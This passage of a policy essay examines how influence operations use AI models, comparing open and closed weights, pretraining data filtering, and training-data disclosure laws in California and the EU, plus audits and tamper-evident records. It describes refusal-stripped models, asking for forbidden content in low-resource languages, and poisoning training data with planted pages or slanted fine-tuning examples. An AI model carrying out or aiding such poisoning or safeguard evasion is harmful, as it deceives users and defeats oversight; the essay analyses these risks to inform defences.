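Real influence operations have mostly used AI for simpler work. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes a Russian network that set up more than 300 websites that year, most of them posing as news outlets. The security company thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from Russian military intelligence. The network uses a language model to rewrite articles taken from real news outlets, often with a pro-Russian slant.

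CopyCop probably used a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B that someone else had already stripped of its refusals and posted online, so its operators did not need the skill to do this themselves. In January 2025 Dougan complained about the Western bias of existing models and said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune on. This is close to what critics of open weights fear, since a state-backed group ran a public model on its own servers and wanted to retrain it on state media.

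The model was not very good. One article on a fake American news site included the model's disclaimer that it could not visit websites and would rely on information up to January 2023. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at following instructions, which would explain such mistakes. Newer open-weight models are much more capable than Llama 3 8B, so this problem has probably shrunk.

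Other operations used closed models. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian operation in Latin America that used a fake research centre as a front. The centre's local staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators had ChatGPT create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. But they used it mainly to write internal reports for a superior, according to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

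Investigators often rate such operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. An operation in category 3 has reached several communities on several platforms, and one in category 4 has reached mainstream media. The table combines Recorded Future's rating of CopyCop with OpenAI's ratings of three operations, two of them from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

| Operation | Models | Rating |
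|---|---|---|
| CopyCop | Llama 3, on its own servers | Usually 3 or 4, and 5 at its peak |
| Accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian media network | ChatGPT | Top of 3 |
| Pro-Russian articles planted in African media | ChatGPT, and apparently Gemini for images | Low end of 4 |
| Fake research centre in Latin America | ChatGPT | 5 |

Four cases are too few to show which kind of model is more useful to manipulators, but nothing in them suggests that an operation needs open weights to succeed.

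### What a ban achieves

A provider can at least ban the people it catches. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that it banned, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another, which promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. But banned users can come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions a probably Russian operation that returned and had ChatGPT write video prompts, apparently to use with other models. OpenAI also does not offer its models in Russia, but the Russian operators in Latin America got around this with VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

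Manipulators can also switch to an open model. In October 2025 a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's reports described a much larger programme that employed hundreds of people and ran Chinese open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own computers.

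The refusal seems to have barely hindered the operators, but OpenAI learned of the programme because the user had brought the plans and reports to ChatGPT. It then banned the account and published its findings. If the user had written those reports with DeepSeek on a local machine, no provider would have seen them. Closed models therefore help investigators even when they do not stop the operation.

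It is hard to compare how often manipulators use open and closed models. Providers of closed models can read suspicious conversations and publish reports about them, but outsiders have to rely on leftover text, shared servers or leaks to find operations that run their own models. Operations with open models are therefore probably more common than the published cases suggest.

### Text, audiences and dominant providers

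Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, argued in 2024 that AI had not solved the manipulator's main problem, distribution. According to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, he said AI helped operators produce more text and better translations but did not help them put this material in front of people in a credible way.

A batch of tweets linked to Rybar supports this. Someone generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six different X accounts each posted one. The most viewed came from an account with more than 600,000 followers and had over 150,000 views. The least viewed came from an account with 827 followers and had 57 views. The campaign against Takaichi also struggled to reach an audience, and none of its YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views. Of the 35 American-themed sites that Recorded Future attributed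 to CopyCop, only six had carried its own fabricated stories or been mentioned on social media. CopyCop got most of its reach from sympathetic influencers.

If propagandists are limited mainly by how many people they can reach, cheaper text does not help them much. An Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 got little response to its social media comments. It did better with seven fake journalists who placed nearly 100 articles in existing outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Operators planted such articles long before chatbots existed, although ChatGPT made them easier to write and pitch.

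The argument has two weaknesses. First, Nimmo was talking about posts and articles, while a chatbot can hold a separate conversation with each user. In Hackenburg's experiments, conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. A manipulator who built a popular app on a retuned model would have both an audience and a persuasive format. Second, text can reach people through other AI systems. Dougan has said openly that he wants to influence what models learn. A model can treat a false story as well confirmed if it appears on CopyCop's websites, in African and Middle Eastern media and in posts by pro-Russian journalists. A group with a cheap open model could therefore reach the users of a closed one, even if the closed model's provider did nothing wrong beyond collecting those pages.

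Advocates of transparency can also reply that a dominant provider has a far larger audience than any influence operation. If 2% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users asked about a topic on which it was slanted, the slant would reach 24 million people. To match that, CopyCop's 300 websites would each need 80,000 readers, who would have to find the sites and believe them, while ChatGPT's users already trust it enough to ask.

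But CopyCop exists, and nobody has shown that ChatGPT carries a planted slant. If the chance of such a slant were 1%, its expected audience would be 240,000, which a successful influence operation could exceed. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how likely a large provider is to manipulate its users, which outsiders cannot check. There is also little reason to choose between the two risks if developers can reduce one without increasing the other.

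### Filtering dangerous knowledge before training

Developers of open models can keep dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data, a defence that fine-tuning does not easily undo. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed material that could help someone make biological weapons. The models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks and resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, using 300 million tokens. A model that has only learned to refuse still has the knowledge, so an attacker just has to remove the refusals. If the data was filtered, the attacker has to find the dangerous material and teach it to the model. Zingg and colleagues call filtering one of the few safeguards that still work after a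 developer publishes the weights.

Filtering training data suits biological weapons because the dangerous knowledge is fairly specialised. A developer can remove technical papers on dangerous viruses and keep most of biology. Persuasion can't be separated out this way, because models learn it from speeches, advertisements, newspaper columns, court judgments and ordinary arguments, and a model trained without these would be a poor assistant. Filtering is harder still because the most persuasive models in Hackenburg's experiments mainly supplied a lot of relevant information, which is also what people want from a model that explains a pension scheme.

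Filtering also did not stop O'Brien's models from using dangerous information in the prompt. This weakness would matter even more for propaganda. CopyCop gives its model an existing article to rewrite, so the story does not need to be in the model's training data. A developer could make the original model less slanted by removing state propaganda from the training data, but a manipulator could put the propaganda back with fine-tuning.

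### Why the risk comes mainly from the weights

Nearly all of the critics' argument depends on published weights. A manipulator needs them to fine-tune a model, run it unmonitored or pass off an altered copy as the original. Attackers can also use published weights to develop tricks that get around safety rules, and Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that such tricks sometimes work on other models.

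The case for transparency, by contrast, depends largely on the data, because outsiders would search it for planted examples. Nobel and colleagues argue that policymakers should judge the openness of each component separately, because openness can help with one goal and hurt another. They criticise the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for treating "open source" and "open weight" as the same thing.

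If a developer published training data without the weights, attackers could see which languages are rare in the safety training and ask for forbidden content in those languages, where models often refuse less reliably. But attackers can already find these languages by testing the closed model, so the data would mostly save them time.

Attackers could also learn which websites a developer collects, and plant material there before the developer gathers data for its next model. The danger is greater if the developer publishes only a list of addresses, because someone who gained control of one could replace the page before another developer downloaded it. Publishing a hash of each page would expose the change. Publishing the exact filtering code would help attackers write poisoned text that gets through, although this is a risk of publishing the pipeline and not the data.

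A propagandist can download a finished open-weight model for free, so even one with enough money to train a model on published data would have little reason to do so.

Two kinds of data deserve more caution. The first is material that a developer filtered out of its training text. If a developer publishes both the final text and the pool it chose from, as Ai2 does, anyone can compare the two to find what was removed. If that included material on biological weapons, they would have a ready-made collection of what the developer considered dangerous. It would be safer to show that part of the pool only to trusted researchers. The second is data that records what changes people's minds. Hackenburg's persuasion training relied on conversations with measured changes of opinion. These are scarce, but a chatbot company could collect far more of them. Publishing them might help a manipulator more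 than publishing another small model would.

These exceptions cover a small part of most training datasets. Publishing the rest helps manipulators much less than publishing the weights. A developer who fears retuning could therefore publish the data and keep the weights closed, though none has done so yet. But outsiders could not then examine the model's internal activity or confirm for themselves that the published data had produced the model.

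How much retuning risk is added by publishing the weights of a fully transparent model depends on which open models are already available. CopyCop can keep its copy of Llama 3 whatever anyone else does. Another open model of similar ability would hardly change the risk, but a much more persuasive one would.

### The open-weights letter and tiered release

In July 2026 more than 200 companies and other organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The signatories include Google, Meta, Nvidia and Hugging Face, as well as OpenAI, which keeps its leading models closed. Anthropic did not sign. Many signatories sell chips, computing or software to people who run open models, so they would gain from what the letter asks for.

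The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights after release and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but argues that defenders need capable models too and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. The first argument is about cyberattacks, where defenders can use a model to find and fix weaknesses. Persuasion has no obvious equivalent, since people's susceptibility to a convincing argument cannot be fixed like a software flaw. The second argument supports transparency, but releasing weights alone would do little to provide it. The letter asks the government to invest in shared datasets, but it does not ask developers to publish the data behind their models.

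Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can currently release a model that another would consider too dangerous. They propose tiered release, in which developers could publish models that pass tests of how dangerous they are, and would restrict or withhold those that pose a credible threat. Zingg and colleagues add that developers should assume someone will tamper with the model, so they would have to fine-tune it for misuse themselves and then measure how much harm it could do.

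Tiers based on general capability would probably work better for biological weapons and cyberattacks than for manipulation. In Hackenburg's experiments, a model trained with ten times as much computing power shifted opinions by only about 1.6 points more, and a small model with a good reward model outperformed some much larger ones. A size limit would therefore let through models that are already persuasive enough to misuse. Regulators could test for persuasion directly, but they would have to decide how much persuasiveness to allow in a product meant partly to explain and advise. They would also have no power over copies already in circulation.

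## Disclosure rules and confidential audits for models that stay closed

A company that keeps its model's weights private avoids the risk that outsiders will retune the model, but they know only what the company chooses or is legally required to disclose. Companies currently disclose very little about their training data.

### What companies disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is one of the few measures that track AI companies' disclosures over time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company reveals the size of its training data. Seven of the companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled the other six (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model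 developers*, 2025).

The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in a middle group that averaged 36. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30, even though they published model weights.

Twenty of the indicators concern training data, one of the topics companies disclosed least about. Twelve cover how the developer acquired the data, including its five largest sources of licensed text and the instructions it gave to people who wrote training examples. Three cover how the developer processed the data. The other five cover the data's size, languages and subjects, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether outsiders could replicate it from the description.

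Most of these disclosures would be too coarse to expose a deliberately planted bias. For example, a few hundred poisoned documents would never be among a company's five largest sources. The instructions to human writers would reveal more, because a company that wanted examples favouring one product might have to ask the writers for them.

The drop from 58 to 40 may overstate how much companies have retreated. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team changed the indicators and made several stricter, so the same disclosure could earn fewer points. The 2025 edition, which appears to be the latest, also added four companies, including the two with the lowest scores. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, and Mistral lost 37 points in a year when it did not write one, but Meta wrote one and still lost 29. Some companies also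 stopped disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, for example, reported its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

### Reasons for secrecy

Copyright is probably developers' strongest motive for keeping training data secret. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its training data, and a public list of training texts would show other authors whether they had a claim. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that such lawsuits have encouraged developers to be opaque.

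Companies also worry about competitors. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI described its datasets as trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Disclosure could also compromise privacy, because OpenAI, for example, may train on people's ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. A publisher that licenses its archive to a developer would lose much of what it sells if the developer posted the archive online.

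Secrecy can also hinder attackers. In the scenario that Banerjee and Aarne describe, foreign agents must steal engineers' credentials to study a company's data filters and write poisoned code that gets past them. If the company had published its filters, the agents could have studied them without stealing credentials.

These are good reasons not to publish everything, but most of them do not rule out confidential inspection. Competitors, attackers and people curious about strangers' conversations learn nothing if a few inspectors examine the data on the company's own computers. Each inspector is another person who could leak it, but the company's staff and contractors already pose the same risk. If a licensing contract forbids showing the archive to third parties, the company could negotiate an exception or a law could create one.

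Copyright is a harder problem. An inspector who found pirated books in the training data would have evidence that a court might demand, so a company with something to hide would resist even a confidential audit. Legislators could limit inspectors to looking for manipulation and keep their notes out of copyright cases, although authors would understandably object. Even without such limits, a company's fear of being caught infringing copyright is a poor reason to exempt it from checks for manipulation.

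### California's AB 2013

California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under *Civil Code section 3111*, developers must post documentation about their training data before they offer a generative AI system to Californians, whether or not they charge for it. The requirement covers systems released since the start of 2022, and developers must post documentation again whenever they substantially modify one.

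Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains the 12 topics that the documentation must cover. They include:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how they help the system do its job
- the kinds of data and the number of data points, for which a range is enough
- whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it
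- whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and if so why
- when the developer collected the data and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data generated by AI

The law requires only a "high-level summary" of the datasets, not a list of individual works. It exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and national security and defence systems that only a federal entity can use. Small companies and developers of open-weight models get no general exemption.

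AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. A state legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Department of Justice has requested money for enforcement.

xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and taking its trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, complaining of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported.

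xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard arguments on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so the constitutional questions are still open. But Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could threaten other states' disclosure laws too. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief it filed in support of the law, arguing that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems.

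The case also shows why a stricter law would be harder to defend. California's position is stronger because its law requires companies to disclose so little. At the hearing, one judge asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. A law that required companies to publish the data itself would make that question much harder to answer.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems together in five short paragraphs. OpenAI writes that it uses public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, amounting to "trillions of tokens". It does not name any datasets, partners or websites.

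Anthropic's filing is longer, but Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, doubts that it meets even the law's minimum requirements. For example, Anthropic put the size of its datasets at "billions of tokens", which Johnston considers at least 10,000 times too low. Asked whether the data included aggregate consumer information, Anthropic answered that it might, to the extent that the collected data contained any. Johnston suspects that Claude wrote the document, mainly because an AI detector classified all of it as machine-written. These early filings could influence many others. The law firm Goodwin (2026) observed that other developers seemed to be waiting to see what OpenAI and Anthropic would do.

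### The EU's summary template

The EU's AI Act is more demanding on paper. Article 53(1)(d) requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The summary covers data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but not documents a model retrieves while answering a question.

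The level of detail depends on where the data came from:

| Source of data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, meaning more than 3% of all the public datasets used for that type of data, and a general description of the rest |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
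| Pages the developer crawled | The crawler's name and behaviour, the collection period, the types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Users' data | Which of the developer's services it came from |
| Synthetic data | The names of the models that generated it if they are on the market, otherwise a description of them |

Developers do not have to reveal the exact mix of sources. They report the total amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, the largest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens". Smaller companies can list fewer domain names. Developers of open-source models must also follow these rules, although the Act exempts them from some other duties.

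The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Office can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

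The prospect of fines seems to have prompted developers to publish more summaries. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries in January 2026 and found only four, plus a similar document from Microsoft. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began. In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that many of the documents were very hard to find.

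Blankvoort and colleagues also graded the summaries they found, using 242 criteria. The Swiss model Apertus, whose data is already public, did best. But a good grade shows only that a developer filled in the template properly, so a company could earn one while disclosing almost nothing about its training data. The image company Bria got an A for usefulness and a B+ for transparency with a summary that described only licensed data, about which the template requires hardly any information.

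OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives more detail than its Californian filing. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. It also says that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated some of the training data, as did unnamed internal and third-party models. Where the template requires domain names, OpenAI lists only types of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". The Commission's notice may have encouraged this, because it also describes the list as a summary "in a summarised narrative form".

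### What a truthful summary can leave out

Suppose OpenAI had paid contractors to write 10,000 conversations in which an assistant recommends one airline, and had trained GPT-6 Astra on them. Nothing suggests that it did, but it would not have had to change its filings in California or the EU. In California, the conversations would count as information that human trainers provide, and in the EU, they would fit OpenAI's statement that it and its vendors "create data to help our models improve on a wide variety of tasks".

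Planted web pages would be just as hard to find. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment would make up less than one in every 23 million tokens of GPT-6 Astra's training text. Even the full list of domain names would show only where the developer had collected the most material, and an attacker could post a few hundred documents on sites that appear on every developer's list.

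The EU template could still help with slants that come from large sources. A full list of domains might show that a model had learned heavily from one government's news sites. But most of the Chinese state media text that Waight and colleagues found in an open dataset was on other sites, so someone reading the list could easily miss it. The names of the models that wrote synthetic data are more useful. If GPT-6 Astra's disclosure named GPT-5.6, investigators who found a slant in GPT-5.6 would know to look for it in GPT-6 Astra.

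The filings also give companies a reason not to lie, since a false one could lead to a fine. But this deterrent is weak when companies can meet the requirement with a vague but true statement.

Orr objects that even a much more detailed summary would not explain why somebody included particular material in a dataset. Outsiders do not know how AI companies' crawlers decide which pages to collect first, for example, and research suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked English-language sites. People build datasets through improvised decisions and later write documentation that makes the process look orderly. Orr compares the current disclosures to "transparency theater", a phrase from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, and doubts that requiring more detail of the same kind would make companies accountable.

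This matters for hidden manipulation because those decisions reveal intent. A list of sources would look the same whether a company collected a manufacturer's press releases by chance or the manufacturer paid to have them included. But Orr's argument is weaker against publishing the data itself. If thousands of fine-tuning examples all recommended the same airline, people would be suspicious even without knowing how the examples got there. A manipulator who had to publish reasons could also invent them. The instructions, messages and approvals that staff produce while building a dataset are harder to invent, but they are also what companies are least likely to publish.

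### Looking behind the summaries

Other safeguards could reveal more about a closed model than a public summary does, without publishing its data. They would catch different kinds of manipulation.

| Safeguard | What it could catch | What it would miss | Whom the public must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published system prompts | Instructions to favour a person, party or product | Anything trained into the weights or added by other software | The company, to publish every instruction it uses |
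| Tamper-evident training records | Attempts to erase or rewrite what went into a model | Data that nobody recorded | The people who keep the records, and an outsider who reads them |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Deliberate manipulation that several employees know about | Schemes known to only one or two people, and poisoning by outsiders | Employees, to notice and speak up, and somebody to act on what they report |
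| Confidential audits | Suspicious training examples, slanted selection of sources, and evidence of who was responsible | Well-disguised backdoors, and data the company withholds | The auditor, whoever appoints it, and the company to hand over everything |

Publishing system prompts is the easiest of these, because they contain no copyrighted books or private conversations. It would also have covered the clearest known case, the instruction about South Africa that somebody added to Grok. Wan and colleagues include system prompts among their 100 indicators. A useful rule would cover all the instructions that accompany a conversation, including those for search and memory, and require an archive of old versions. Users could do some of the checking by getting the model to repeat its instructions and comparing them with the published text.

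A tamper-evident record shows whether anyone has changed it since it was written. In one simple design, the company writes a daily entry listing the files it trained on, where they came from and who approved them. It then calculates a hash of that entry together with the previous day's hash, and publishes the result. If an executive later deleted the 10,000 airline conversations from the record, the recalculated hashes for that day and every later day would no longer match the published ones. Publishing the hashes reveals nothing about the data, because nobody can work out the entries from them.

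Such a record proves only that an entry is old, not that it is true or complete. Someone who wanted to hide the conversations could leave them out from the start or list them under a harmless name. This would be harder if the training software wrote the record and the people who chose the data could not alter that software. Banerjee and Aarne recommend both tamper-proof logs and records of where training data came from, mainly to protect companies and governments from spies and disloyal staff. They doubt that companies will invest enough in such defences without government help. They also want the government to organise exercises in which security firms try to poison leading models. These exercises would test a company's defences against attacks by others, but a company manipulating its own users could easily pass.

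Whistleblowers can reveal why someone manipulated a model, which the data and weights may not show. The chance that one comes forward depends heavily on how many people know. If 20 employees know about a scheme and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Legal protection that doubled each person's chance to 10% would raise this to 88%. If only two people know, the same protection would raise it from about 10% to 19%.

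Real employees do not decide independently, since they share a boss and often a financial stake in the company. But the calculation suggests that whistleblowers are a better safeguard against a commercial scheme than against a single executive with access to the training system, because a commercial scheme might involve salespeople, lawyers and engineers. A tamper-evident record would make their reports more useful, because an employee could tell a regulator which day's entry to ask for.

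A confidential audit could combine all this evidence. The auditor would need to search the training data freely, including the fine-tuning examples and the ratings, and compare it with what the company had filtered out. Access to the weights would also help, as the auditing game suggests. The auditor would also have to confirm that the data produced the model and that the company was serving that model to the public. Cryptographic and hardware methods for the first check are still immature. A single inspection before release would not be enough, because the company could fine-tune the model again afterward.

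Few companies allow anything like this today. Wan and colleagues found that only some let outsiders assess their models before release, and testing a model reveals much less than reading its training data. The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers among the bodies discussed here, but the Commission says that, in enforcing the summary rule, it will not check whether a developer used specific content. The rule's stated aims mostly concern copyright, privacy, research and competition. The Office could perhaps investigate a suspected slant by using its power to demand documents, but the template does not require it to look for one.

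An audit's value to the public also depends on what the auditor is allowed to say. If the company chose and paid the auditor and could veto the report, users would be little better off than with the company's own promise. An independent auditor could publish its methods and conclusions while keeping the data secret. Other experts could then judge whether it had looked in the right places, but they couldn't repeat its searches and would have to trust its findings. Using several auditors who answer to different governments would reduce this problem, because one might report a slant that another had missed or been told to ignore.
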